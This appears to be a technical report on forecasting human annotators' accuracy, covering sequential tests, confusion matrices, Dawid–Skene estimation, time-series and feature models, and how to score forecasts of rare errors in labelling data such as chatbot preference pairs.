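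Sequential testing reduces the average number of checks by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the worker's score starts at zero. Each right answer adds 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8, and each wrong answer subtracts 0.693, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1. The developer treats the worker as 90% accurate if the score reaches 2.94, and as 80% accurate if it falls to −2.94. Someone who gets the first 25 checks right passes at that point, while our worker has a score of −0.44 after ten checks and needs more.

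By Wald's approximation, a worker whose true accuracy is 90% needs about 72 checks on average, and one at 80% needs about 60, roughly half the fixed number. A worker at 85% needs over a hundred on average, and an unlucky sequence can run past 133. The wide limits matter because the developer looks at the score after every check. Stopping the first time an ordinary 95% interval excludes 90% would fail many more good workers than intended, because each look is another chance for a good worker to fail through bad luck.

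Ertekin and colleagues apply early stopping to items instead of workers, as do Burke and Klein in *Confident in the Crowd* (2021). Their systems ask for another vote on an item only while its answer remains too uncertain, and they update each worker's record according to whether the worker agreed with the final answer. In Burke and Klein's simulations, this method was more accurate than majority voting and cost less, and it needed fewer votes per question as it learned about the workers. The savings depend on having several people available for each item.

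### Which mistakes a worker makes

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a worker tends to make. Suppose two workers label chatbot answers as harmful or acceptable. Each row below shows how often each worker labels one kind of answer correctly.

| | Strict worker | Lenient worker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 95% | 65% |
| Acceptable answers | 65% | 95% |

On a set of checks with equal numbers of harmful and acceptable answers, both workers score 80%. If only 10% of ordinary answers are harmful, the strict worker will be right 68% of the time and the lenient worker 92%. When the strict worker calls one of these ordinary answers harmful, there is a 23% chance that it is, compared with 59% for the lenient worker.

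A confusion matrix is a table of how often a worker gives each answer for each true category. For a two-way question, it contains two separate rates, one for each true category. Ipeirotis (2011) gives a real example in which a worker sorting websites into two categories, G and X, labelled 99.9% of the G sites correctly but only 0.8% of the X sites. That worker would score well on any task made up mostly of G sites.

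The matrix shows only biases that match its categories. For preference pairs, the obvious categories are "first answer better" and "second answer better", which would show whether a worker tends to pick whichever answer comes first. A developer worried that workers favour long answers can use "longer answer better" and "shorter answer better" instead.

Estimating separate error rates also divides a small number of checks into smaller groups. If 10% of items are harmful, ten randomly chosen checks have a 35% chance of including no harmful items. Checking equal numbers of harmful and harmless items solves this, but the developer then has to reweight the two error rates to the ordinary mix before making a forecast, as in the calculation above. With many categories, most cells of the matrix will be nearly empty, so using other workers' data becomes more important. Yang and colleagues describe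 methods that put priors on the matrices for this purpose, as well as simpler "one-coin" models that give each worker a single accuracy.

### Allowing for hard items

A worker's average also depends on which items they happened to get. GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties) gives each worker an ability α and each item an ease β. In the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, the chance of a correct answer is

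1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

A strong worker with α = 2 gets 95% of easy items (β = 1.5) and 67% of hard items (β = 0.35) right, while a weaker worker with α = 1.2 gets 86% and 60%. Suppose each worker has ten checks, with eight hard items for the strong worker and two for the weaker one. The expected number of right answers is then about 7.3 for the strong worker and 8.1 for the weaker one. Comparing their averages would rank the weaker worker higher, even though the strong worker is better on both kinds of item.

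Assigning checks at random makes a worker less likely to get mostly easy or mostly hard items, but ten checks are too few for differences in difficulty to even out. GLAD can correct for these differences if enough other people have answered the same items to show which ones are hard. *CleanPatrick* (2025) applies GLAD to 496,377 votes by 933 medical crowd workers. One worker cast 15,630 votes and others cast only one, so there was plenty of data on some workers and hardly any on others. *Minority Reports* (2025) takes a related approach to image labelling. It estimates worker skill and image ambiguity together and uses them, along with how long the worker has been active, to predict when someone will disagree with the majority, which is not necessarily an error.

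GLAD also simplifies, because when α and β are positive it never predicts worker accuracy below 50%, even on the hardest item. But a fluent answer with a hidden factual error may mislead most careful workers.

### Estimating workers and answers together

Besides gold checks, the pattern of agreement among people who judge the same items is evidence of how accurate each of them is. The Dawid and Skene procedure, outlined earlier, uses this pattern to estimate each worker's accuracy. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that three workers, Ada, Ben and Cal, answer 100 two-way questions, that the two true answers are equally common, and that each worker has the same accuracy whichever answer is true. They agree or disagree as follows.

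| Pattern | Items | Chance the majority is right, first pass | Chance the majority is right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51 | 99% | 99% |
| Ada alone disagrees | 11 | 70% | 51% |
| Ben alone disagrees | 15 | 83% | 84% |
| Cal alone disagrees | 23 | 93% | 94% |

The procedure starts by treating every majority answer as correct. Ada was outvoted 11 times, so the first estimate of her accuracy is 89%. Ben's is 85% and Cal's is 77%.

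The next step is to estimate the answers. When Ada alone disagrees, either she is wrong and the other two are right, with probability proportional to 0.11 × 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.072, or she is right and they are both wrong, with probability proportional to 0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.031. The majority therefore has a 70% chance of being right. The first-pass column shows the results of the same calculation for the other patterns.

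The next step re-estimates each worker's accuracy using fractional credit. Ada gets 0.99 of a right answer for each unanimous item, 0.30 for each item on which she stood alone, 0.83 for each on which Ben stood alone and 0.93 for each on which Cal did. Her total is about 88 out of 100. Ben's falls to 82 and Cal's to 72, because both had been getting full credit for outvoting Ada on items where she may have been right. Repeating both steps brings the estimates to 90%, 80% and 70%. At those accuracies, when Ada disagrees with the other two, she is almost as likely to be right as they are.

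With three workers and a single accuracy each, Joglekar and colleagues reach the same answer in one step. Let q be the share of items on which two workers agree, here 74% for Ada and Ben, 66% for Ada and Cal, and 62% for Ben and Cal. Ada's error rate is

½ − √[(q_AB − ½)(q_AC − ½) / (2(q_BC − ½))] = ½ − √[(0.24 × 0.16) / (2 × 0.12)] = 0.10.

The full Dawid–Skene model replaces the single accuracies with confusion matrices and also estimates how common each category is, but it alternates between the same two steps. The extra detail can improve accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators labelling products, and the model recovered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting. The advantage grew to between 9 and 11 points when the annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false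 alarms. But the simulation drew each vote independently, as the model assumes, so the gains may be smaller with real workers.

Agreement also provides much less information than gold checks. I put Ada's accuracy at exactly 90% above because the example uses expected counts. With real counts, an estimate of her accuracy from 100 jointly answered items would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, the same as from 14 or 15 gold checks. Having more workers answer each item would reduce this error.

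Joglekar and colleagues tested their confidence intervals on three real datasets: photo comparisons, image filtering and student grading. The intervals contained the workers' measured error rates about as often as they should, apart from some shortfall on the grading data at confidence levels below 70%. They did so even though workers made more errors on the same hard items, which breaks the assumption that their errors are independent. For the image-filtering data, the researchers took the majority answer as correct, so that test partly compares estimates based on agreement between workers with error rates also based on agreement.

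Dawid–Skene fails in several situations, and some of them are common in preference data:

- Too few people judge each item. With only Ada and Ben, 74% agreement would fit accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also about 85% each. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three informative workers are enough for a two-way question if their errors are independent given the true answer. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two annotators, both language models, and used 400 human gold labels to anchor the estimates. If one worker judges each pair, as with most of InstructGPT's comparisons, there is no agreement to analyse.
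- Workers make the same mistakes. If Ben and Cal misread the instructions in the same way, they will look accurate and Ada will look careless. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes methods that first group workers whose answers move together, and reports noticeable gains when such dependence exists.
- Most workers are wrong more often than right. Reversing every answer and every accuracy fits the votes equally well, so the procedure needs the assumption that workers generally beat chance.
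- There are many categories and few items. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) blames this combination for the model's poor results on one of its datasets.
- The question has no single right answer. On DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) finds that the model collapses real divisions of opinion into one label.

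The repeated steps can also settle on a solution that is not the best one. Running the procedure from several starting points reduces that risk but does not address the failures in the list.

### How many gold checks to buy

Every gold check uses time that the worker could have spent on an item whose answer the developer doesn't know. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, work out the best division when the aim is accurate combined answers. Their workers estimate quantities such as prices, and each has a personal bias, such as always guessing low. If a worker answers ℓ items, of which k are checks, and the checks alone determine the estimate of the bias, the average squared error of the combined answers is proportional to

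(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k).

More checks improve the estimates of a worker's bias but leave fewer answers on the items of interest. The best number of checks is close to √ℓ, where ℓ is the total number of items the worker answers, so a worker with 100 items should get about ten checks. When workers also differ in how noisy their estimates are, the best number rises to about √(3ℓ), or 17 for the same worker.

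If the developer instead estimates workers and answers together, as Dawid and Skene did, the best number of checks per worker falls to about ℓ/√N, where ℓ is the number of answers per worker and N is the number of items with unknown answers. With 100 answers per worker and 10,000 items, that is one check. This result relies heavily on the model being right. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased workers and fitted a model that assumed no bias, the joint method needed checks for almost half of each worker's items and still did worse than scoring workers on the checks alone.

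Combining many people's answers takes fewer checks per worker (ten) than deciding whether one person is 80% or 90% accurate (133), because errors in estimating individual workers partly cancel in the combined answer. The square-root rule also comes from numerical estimates, such as prices, and a yes-or-no judgment usually contains less information. The rule offers little guidance for preference data with one worker per pair, because there are no combined answers to improve.

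For long jobs, common practice is to use more checks than the square-root rule gives. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) reports a recommendation to make 10–20% of items test questions. For a worker with 1,000 items, that means at least 100 checks, compared with 32 under the square-root rule. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers may recognize checks drawn from a small, repeated set, and their scores on those checks would then overstate their accuracy on other items.

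A developer who can make only a few checks can still allow for uncertainty when comparing workers. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, score each worker on a two-way task by (2w − 1)² − 4v, where w is the share of checks answered correctly and v is the estimated variance of that share. A worker with 8 correct out of 10 scores 0.29, while one with 80 out of 100 scores 0.35, because the larger number of checks makes the estimate less uncertain. In their simulations, the selected workers' combined answers became more accurate as the number of checks rose from 3 to 45.

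Gold can also reveal a bias that every worker shares. In a study by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and every one of them tended to guess too low. Comparing the students with each other would show who guessed lower than the rest, but detecting the shared bias requires the real prices.

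## Forecasting from the order of past judgments and from behaviour

The estimates in the previous section depend on how many checks a worker got right, but not on when, so they are the same for Alice and Bob. To distinguish the two, a forecaster needs a model of how the chance of a right answer changes from one judgment to the next.

### A hidden level of performance

Jung and colleagues give each worker a hidden level of performance, x, which changes with every judgment t:

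x(t) = c + φx(t − 1) + noise

P(right answer at judgment t) = 1 / (1 + e^−x(t))

The noise is normally distributed around zero. The second formula is the logistic function, which the standard reward model also uses. A level of 0 means a 50% chance of a right answer, a level of 1 about 73%, and a level of −1 about 27%. The forecaster has no direct measurement of x and has to infer it from the record of right and wrong answers.

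The parameter φ measures how much of the worker's level at one judgment carries over to the next. If φ is 0.8, good and bad spells tend to last. If it is −0.8, good and bad judgments tend to alternate. If it is 0, the order of past answers doesn't help predict the next judgment, and the forecaster can use the worker's average.

The constant c shifts the level by the same amount at every step. Together with φ, it determines the level at which the worker eventually settles. Call that level L. Leaving the noise aside, a worker who has reached L stays there, so L = c + φL, which gives

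L = c / (1 − φ).

Subtracting L from both sides of the first formula shows that each judgment multiplies the distance from L by φ. After t judgments, the level is

x(t) = L + φᵗ(x(0) − L).

The distance shrinks as long as φ lies between −1 and 1. At φ = 0.9, it halves about every seven judgments.

Jung and colleagues illustrate the model with Alice and Bob, whose records were 1010101010 and 0000101111. Both start at x(0) = −1 with c = 0.1, but φ is −0.9 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob. Alice's long-run level is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05, which gives her a 51% chance of a right answer. Bob's is 0.1/0.1 = 1, which gives him a 73% chance. Without noise, their forecasts are as follows:

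| Judgment | Alice's level | Alice's forecast | Alice's answer | Bob's level | Bob's forecast | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 73% | Right | −0.80 | 31% | Wrong |
| 2 | −0.80 | 31% | Wrong | −0.62 | 35% | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.82 | 69% | Right | −0.46 | 39% | Wrong |
| 6 | −0.51 | 38% | Wrong | −0.06 | 48% | Wrong |
| 7 | 0.56 | 64% | Right | 0.04 | 51% | Right |
| 10 | −0.31 | 42% | Wrong | 0.30 | 58% | Right |
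| 11 | 0.38 | 59% | – | 0.37 | 59% | – |
| 12 | −0.24 | 44% | – | 0.44 | 61% | – |

(The paper gives Bob's first level as −0.5, but 0.1 + 0.9 × (−1) is −0.8. The slip carries through to his later levels and would take his forecast past one half at the fifth judgment instead of the seventh.)

If we read every forecast above 50% as "right" and the rest as "wrong", the model matches all ten of Alice's answers and nine of Bob's. This shows that the same two parameters can produce either pattern, but it isn't evidence for the model, because Jung and colleagues picked the numbers to make the point. The eleventh forecast is the same for both workers, while the twelfth differs by 17 percentage points. The counting rule from the start of this report gave Alice a much higher chance of getting the eleventh item right, at 83%. With φ = −0.9, each of Alice's swings is a tenth smaller than the last, although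 nothing in her actual record suggests that they are shrinking.

The table leaves out the noise, so its forecasts don't respond to the answers. With noise in the model, each answer is evidence about the worker's current level. A right answer raises the estimate of x, a wrong one lowers it, and φ determines how much of that change carries over to the next judgment. If Bob suddenly got three items wrong, his forecast would fall, then recover towards 73% if the errors stopped.

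Under the formula, a worker tends to improve if they start below L and decline if they start above it, whatever the sign of c. Jung and colleagues instead interpret a positive c as a sign of improvement and a negative one as a sign of decline. If Bob had started at x = 2, an 88% chance of being right, he would have declined towards 73% with the same positive c. Jung and colleagues also convert L directly into a long-run accuracy, which is only approximately right once there is noise. If Bob's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, his level will vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√(1 − 0.81), or 1.15. Because the logistic curve flattens out near 100%, his accuracy falls more in bad spells than it rises in good ones, and he will be right about 69% of the time.

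Donmez and colleagues had used a special case of this model, with c = 0 and φ = 1 for every annotator. The level is then a random walk, equal to the previous level plus noise. A random walk has no long-run level to return to, and the best guess about any future level is the current one. If both models put Bob at 0.30 after ten judgments, the random walk predicts that he will stay there, while the other model predicts that he will climb towards 1. The random walk cannot represent Alice's alternation, but fixing c and φ leaves much less to estimate. Donmez and colleagues' method also needs no gold labels, and they report that it tracked the true accuracy of their simulated annotators quite well.

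Estimating c and φ for each worker is hard because knowing whether an answer is right or wrong reveals little about x. Jung and colleagues warn that the usual two-step procedure, the kind Dawid and Skene used, can settle on a poor solution, so they use a more stable variant. They learned from each worker's first ten judgments and then forecast the rest one at a time. Ten answers are too few to estimate φ precisely, since even the plain correlation between neighbouring answers has a standard error of about 0.3 at that length.

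The model still forecast most workers' answers better than running accuracy did, and on a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, it did better for all but seven workers. The paper reports 63 workers in its data description and 73 in its results. Workers made 163 judgments on average, but three made more than 600 each, so most made fewer than 163.

The model did less well when other researchers tried it on new tasks. Yin and Chen (2016), in *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, had people on Mechanical Turk find words in a grid of letters, classify butterflies, or look for typing errors. The time-series model was exactly as accurate as running accuracy at forecasting the quality of the next piece of work on the typing errors, 0.4 percentage points less accurate on the word puzzles, and 2 points less accurate on the butterflies. Each person did only nine or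 ten tasks, so the model had very little data to learn from.

Yin and Chen's model scored much better than running accuracy on the measure that penalises confident mistakes. But the forecasts started at the fourth task, when a worker with three good results has a running accuracy of 100%, which implies that a poor result has zero probability. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure would have lowered that forecast to 80% without any model of time, so this comparison is not good evidence that the order of the answers helps.

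### Thirteen features for each worker

A year after the time-series model, Jung and Lease, in *A Discriminative Approach to Predicting Assessor Accuracy*, turned its estimates into inputs for a broader forecast. They described the state of each worker after every judgment with thirteen features:

- running accuracy, and three versions of it with imaginary judgments added;
- the long-run accuracy, c and φ from the time-series model;
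- whether the latest answer was right, and whether it changed the running accuracy;
- the number of judgments so far, and the time the latest one took;
- whether the topic had just changed, and how familiar the worker was with it.

The three adjusted accuracies use very different priors. The optimistic one adds 16 imaginary right answers and one wrong one, the pessimistic one adds one right and 16 wrong, and the neutral one adds half a right answer and half a wrong one. A worker with eight right answers out of ten therefore gets 89% under the optimistic prior, 33% under the pessimistic and 77% under the neutral.

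The forecast itself is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature f by a weight β, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

P(next answer is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₁₃f₁₃)).

Jung and Lease fitted a separate set of weights for each worker. They started with the worker's first 20 judgments, forecast the 21st, compared the worker's actual answer with the expert's, and updated the weights before forecasting the 22nd. With so few answers, a regression on thirteen features can fit almost any sequence of right and wrong answers, including one produced by coin flips. They therefore used L1 regularization, which penalizes large weights and tends to set the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. They chose the weights that maximized the log probability of the worker's record minus 0.01 × (|β₁| + … + |β₁₃|).

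The judgments came from a 2011 exercise in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In it, 762 workers made 89,624 judgments of how relevant web pages were to search queries. Jung and Lease merged "relevant" and "strongly relevant", kept the 3,275 pairs of query and page that NIST's experts had also judged, and dropped workers with fewer than 20 judgments. That left 54 workers with an average of 154 judgments each. A worker may have judged other pages between two consecutive entries in the remaining data.

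| Method | Next judgments forecast correctly |
|---|---|
| Thirteen-feature model | 80.2% |
| Time-series model | 62.1% |
| Accuracy with optimistic prior | 60.1% |
| Running accuracy | 59.9% |
| Accuracy with neutral prior | 59.9% |
| Accuracy with pessimistic prior | 52.2% |

The feature model forecast better than running accuracy for 52 of the 54 workers and worse for one. Most of the improvement came from workers who were right about half the time. Running accuracy is nearly useless for them, so a better model has a lot of room to improve on it. Such workers were common. In the earlier study, which drew on the same collection, workers matched the experts on only 59% of judgments on average. For a worker who is right 95% of the time, always forecasting "right" already succeeds 95% of the time. The next section looks at whether a model can improve on that.

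An 18-point lead over the time-series model is surprisingly large. If a worker's next result depended only on the latest one, a forecaster could reach 80% accuracy only if the worker repeated or reversed the latest result four times in five. The time-series model can represent both patterns, so it should have achieved much of the same gain in accuracy.

The way Jung and Lease used the time-series model may explain its score of 62.1%. They write that all the older models always forecast a right answer for a worker whose accuracy is above one half. That is true of running accuracy, but the time-series model alternates between forecasting right and wrong answers for Alice, even though her long-run accuracy is 51%. If Jung and Lease rounded the model's long-run accuracy instead of its estimate for the next judgment, the score understates how well the model can predict.

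They also assume that the NIST expert is always right, and leave genuine disagreement for future work. This may have made the judgments easier to forecast. Suppose an expert reads the query "jaguar" as being about the car, and a careful worker reasonably counts pages about the animal as relevant too. If the worker judges eight pages about animals in a row, the record will show eight consecutive errors. A model that uses past errors to predict later ones will forecast the next "error" correctly, but it will be predicting the worker's disagreement with one expert about one topic.

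The 80.2% also depends on having an expert's answer for every judgment immediately after the worker gives it, and a project with all those answers wouldn't need the worker. *Forecasting Crowd Work Quality via Multi-dimensional Features of Workers* (Jung and Lease, 2015) reports that accuracy drops to about 70% when the model can learn only from each worker's first 30 judgments.

To find out which features mattered, Jung and Lease ran a separate search for the best subset of features for each worker.

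| Feature | Workers for whom the search kept it (of 54) |
|---|---|
| Long-run accuracy from the time-series model | 49 |
| Accuracy with optimistic prior | 43 |
| Accuracy with pessimistic prior | 39 |
| c | 28 |
| Number of judgments so far | 27 |
| Whether the latest answer was right | 23 |
| Change in running accuracy | 22 |
| Running accuracy | 20 |
| φ | 19 |
| Accuracy with neutral prior | 16 |
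| Time on the latest judgment | 10 |
| Change of topic | 7 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 5 |

A model with only the top five features was 7–10% less accurate than the full one, and it still beat all the older methods.

These counts are hard to interpret because several features are nearly the same. Running accuracy and the neutral version differ by at most a few points after 20 judgments, so once the search has kept one, adding the other helps little. The search may have kept the optimistic and pessimistic versions so often more because the difference between them tracks time than because they measure accuracy. After n judgments, that difference is always 15/(n + 17), however many the worker got right. A regression that gives the two versions opposite weights can therefore represent a steady improvement or decline as the worker does more. The number of judgments carries the same information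 more directly, and the search kept it for half the workers.

The low counts for topic are weak evidence against Yan and colleagues' view that people know different parts of a subject, because Jung and Lease define both topic features by the judgment the worker has just made. They didn't test whether the topic of the next page helps predict the next judgment. Knowing that the next page is about tax law could matter a great deal, even if it matters little that the worker has just moved from football to tax law.

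None of these studies has tested the feature model on other data. Yin and Chen wanted to compare their methods with it but decided they couldn't, because its features were too closely tied to the TREC judgments.

### Time on task

Most platforms record how long a worker spends on each item, so evidence about time is easy to collect. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015) studied 74 workers in the United States and 25 in India, who earned one cent per judgment for deciding whether a web address described a person, place or thing named in a news article. In both groups, very fast and very slow judgments were less accurate than the rest. A very fast answer may be a guess, and a very slow one may come from a worker who accepted the task and then did something else.

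Within a single item, the pattern could be quite different. Thirteen items had a correct match and enough judgments to examine. People who took longer did significantly better on three of them and significantly worse on two, and the other eight showed no clear trend. Venanzi and colleagues attribute this to how difficult each item is. Almost anyone can confirm at a glance that a page called "Switzerland" is about Switzerland, and the best judgments on one such item took between 5 and 20 seconds. "Southern Avenue" is ambiguous, so a careful worker has to open the page and read it.

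Their model, BCCTime, builds on the confusion matrices that Dawid and Skene used. It gives each worker a probability of making a genuine attempt and each item a time window in which genuine attempts should fall. An answer from outside the window counts as a guess and does not affect the estimated true answer. The model learns the windows and the workers' habits together, without gold labels.

To measure how much the times contributed, the researchers ran the same model without them. They compared the two versions by the chance of scoring a randomly chosen true match above a randomly chosen false one. Including times raised this chance only from 77.4% to 78.0% for the American workers, but from 61.8% to 69.3% for the Indian workers. The Indian workers were less accurate (68% of their judgments were right, compared with 77%), and the model classed far more of them as unlikely to make genuine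 attempts. Times therefore seem most useful where many people aren't trying. On a third task, sorting tweets about the weather, BCCTime found an average of 73.0% of the tweets in each category, barely more than the 72.7% that a simple majority vote found.

These results may explain why Jung and Lease's feature search so rarely kept the time spent. A logistic regression gives time a single weight, so more time must either always raise or always lower a worker's predicted chance of being correct. It can't represent a worker who does badly at both extremes, and it doesn't account for whether the item was "Switzerland" or "Southern Avenue". The feature also measured time spent on the previous page.

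This last point also applies to BCCTime, because the time spent on a judgment is known only after the worker finishes it. That time can't help decide who should get the item, but it can help decide which finished judgments to review. For preference pairs, the window would have to depend on the length of the two answers. Ten seconds may be enough to choose between two greetings, but it is too short to read two 800-word essays.

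### Clicks, scrolls and pauses

A web page can record much more than the total time. In 2018, Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (*Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*) logged clicks, scrolling, mouse movements, key presses, copying, pasting and window switches while 106 people judged search results. They tried to predict from the logs which judgments were right, using the 3,984 judgments that had both a log and an expert's answer.

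Their best behavioural method counted short sequences of actions, such as a click followed by a scroll, and gave the counts to a random forest. A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and takes their most common answer.

| Information used | Judgments classified correctly | Same, for workers not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict "right") | 65.6% | 65.6% |
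| Behaviour during the judgment | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Worker's past accuracy for each category | 69.6% | Not available |
| Behaviour and past accuracy | 70.3% | Not available |

Behaviour improves predictions only slightly. Predictions based on it are about three percentage points more accurate than a rule that requires no data. Combining it with the worker's record adds 0.7 points over the record alone, which is about the size of the sampling error in either accuracy figure. The choice of method also matters. A single decision tree, like the one earlier researchers had used, was right only 61.5% of the time, and a prediction that ignored the logs would have been more accurate. The researchers also tried a neural network, but it performed worse than the better methods, probably because they had too little data to train it.

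More encouragingly, the right-hand column shows that behaviour worked just as well for people the model had never seen, who would have no correctness record. A project that hires many people for short periods could therefore use logs from the first item, provided it already has logs and gold labels from others doing the same task. As with BCCTime, the signal arrives only with the judgment. Forecasting the next judgment would require testing whether careless behaviour on one item predicts an error on the following one, and Goyal and colleagues leave longer sequences of that kind to future work.

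Workers may also change their behaviour once they know that their scrolling is used to assess them. They can easily scroll to the bottom of a page without reading it, and a worker who reads quickly on a large screen may not need to scroll.

### Bonuses and hidden states

An employer knows some facts about the next judgment in advance because it controls them, such as whether it has offered a bonus for good work. Yin and Chen used this fact, along with the worker's results so far, to forecast whether the next piece of work would be good. In one of their tasks, 300 people each received 45 cents for nine word puzzles, and on 37% of the puzzles they could earn another five cents by finding more than 80% of the hidden words.

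One of their seven models assumes that a worker is always in one of a few hidden states, such as focused or distracted, whereas in the model of Jung and colleagues the level can take any value. In the hidden-state model, a bonus can affect both the worker's chance of changing state and the quality of the work within a state.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a focused worker does good work 90% of the time and a distracted one 50%. If there is an 80% chance that the worker is focused before the current item, the forecast chance of good work is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. If the worker then does bad work, the chance that the worker was focused falls to (0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 44%.

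A focused worker stays focused for the next item 90% of the time. A distracted worker recovers 10% of the time without a bonus and 40% of the time with one. A bonus therefore raises the chance that the worker will be focused from 46% to 62%, and the forecast chance of a correct judgment from 68% to 75%. An employer could use the difference to decide when a bonus is worth paying.

Yin and Chen trained their models on 80% of the workers, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits of the data. The hidden-state model was about 2 percentage points more accurate than running accuracy on the puzzles and the butterflies, and about 1 point more accurate on the typing errors. A random forest did slightly better, beating running accuracy by 2.5, 3.0 and 1.7 points. The forest's most useful input was the share of good work the person had done so far, which is the same as running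 accuracy. Among the inputs about bonuses, the most useful was how often the person had been offered one so far.

The researchers attribute the improvement to modelling the bonuses, which may be partly right. But the seven new models also learned from other workers, while running accuracy and the time-series model used only the record of the person being forecast. With three to nine results per person, data from other workers should help even if bonuses have no effect. Consistent with this, all seven models did worse than the time-series model on the puzzles when they had only 12 other workers to learn from, and almost all did better with 48. A fairer test would have included a model that learned from other workers but ignored the bonuses.

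### Learning, fatigue and drift

Running accuracy is slow to respond when a worker changes. Imagine a worker who gets 90% of the first 100 judgments right and then, perhaps from boredom, only 60%. After another 50 judgments the running accuracy is still 80%. A simple remedy is to give recent answers more weight:

new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × latest answer.

If the estimate stood at 90% when the worker changed, it will be at about 62% after the same 50 judgments. But this estimate is noisier. For a worker who stays at 90%, it is typically off by 5 points, compared with 3 points for a running accuracy based on 100 judgments. The running accuracy is therefore better if workers' accuracy is mostly stable.

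Data from Goyal and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much workers' accuracy varies. They also tried to predict each worker's accuracy over the latest five judgments, which had a variance of 0.053 across their data. If every worker had always had a 65.6% chance of being right, independently on each judgment, chance alone would have produced a variance of 0.656 × 0.344/5, or 0.045. The remainder corresponds to a spread in true accuracy of about 10 percentage points, which includes both lasting differences between workers and all their changes over time. This suggests that most workers in that study changed fairly little, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains from time patterns in the TREC data. The TREC workers may have been unusually erratic, or their errors may have come in runs for reasons such as the jaguar pages.

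If a project hands out its easy items first, everyone's accuracy will fall over the session, so a decline isn't always a sign of fatigue. Random ordering prevents this problem. Where the order is already fixed, a forecaster can compare the worker with others who answered the same items at a different point in their sessions. A model like GLAD makes this adjustment automatically.

Average accuracy can rise with experience even when no worker improves, because the less accurate workers may leave sooner. Suppose that half of a workforce is right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, and that the weaker half quits after 50 judgments. Average accuracy will then rise from 75% to 90%. Tracking each worker separately avoids mistaking this for learning, which is a good reason to keep per-worker records even when they are too short for individual forecasts.

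The time-series model can represent a worker who improves or declines towards a plateau. When φ is positive, the expected level moves in only one direction, so the model can represent a worker who learns for an hour and then tires only as a long run of lucky noise followed by unlucky noise. Fatigue should fade overnight while most learning should survive, but Jung and Lease's count of judgments so far doesn't distinguish between the 200th judgment of a long day and the first one the next morning. Recording the time since the last break would be an easy improvement.

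The recent models in *Minority Reports* and by Chew and colleagues account for time on the job or fatigue, but they deal with tasks other than choosing between chatbot answers. Preference pairs add a difficulty, because a worker's standard can change without any loss of care. After reading 300 chatbot answers, a worker may grow tired of bulleted lists and start marking them down. In a record of which judgments were right or wrong, this change would look the same as fatigue.

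Repeated items could distinguish fatigue from a change of standard without any gold labels. Suppose a worker is perfectly consistent early in the day. In one case, the worker tires, attends to only 60% of the late items and guesses on the rest. In the other, the worker stays attentive but has adopted a new standard that reverses the choice on 20% of pairs.

| When the worker saw the pair | Matching answers if tired | Matching answers if the standard changed |
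|---|---|---|
| Twice early | 100% | 100% |
| Once early, once late | 80% | 80% |
| Twice late | 68% | 100% |

A developer who repeats morning items in the afternoon gets 80% agreement in both cases and learns only that something has changed. The developer can tell the cases apart by showing some pairs twice in the afternoon, though memory is more likely to inflate the agreement when the gap is so short.

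## Testing whether a forecast improves on the worker's average

The thirteen-feature model scored 80% on workers who made errors about 40% of the time. For careful workers, the same kind of score can be misleading. Suppose a worker who is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 judgments, and a forecast of those errors flags 60% of them along with 10% of the correct judgments. That produces 125 flags, 95 of which are false alarms. A reviewer who rechecks the flagged judgments will find 30 errors, compared with about six in a random 125.

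Plain accuracy undervalues this forecast. The forecast correctly flags 30 errors and leaves 855 correct judgments unflagged, so it scores 88.5%. Always predicting "right" scores 95% but finds no errors. Accuracy gives false alarms and missed errors equal weight, and because there are 19 correct judgments for every error, false alarms account for most of the forecast's lost accuracy.

### Scoring forecasts of rare errors

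Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be errors, here 30/125, or 24%. Reviewers can use it to estimate their workload, which here is about four rechecks for each error found. Recall is the share of errors that the forecast flags, here 30/50, or 60%. The developer can use it to estimate how many errors will remain. If reviewers correct all 30 flagged errors, 20 are left, and the error rate falls from 5% to 2%.

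Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If a forecast flagged the same shares of errors and correct judgments for a worker who is right 59% of the time, its precision would be 81%. A developer therefore can't assume that precision measured on one workforce will hold for a more accurate one.

Jung and colleagues recommend the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, when one outcome is much more common than the other. But the score depends on which outcome is the target. With errors as the target, our forecast scores 0.34 and always predicting "right" scores 0. With correct judgments as the target, our forecast scores 0.94 and always predicting "right" scores 0.97. Jung and colleagues seem to have used correct judgments as the target. They report F1 scores above 0.8 for workers who were right more than 70% of the time, but always predicting "right" would score 0.82 for a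 worker who was right 70% of the time.

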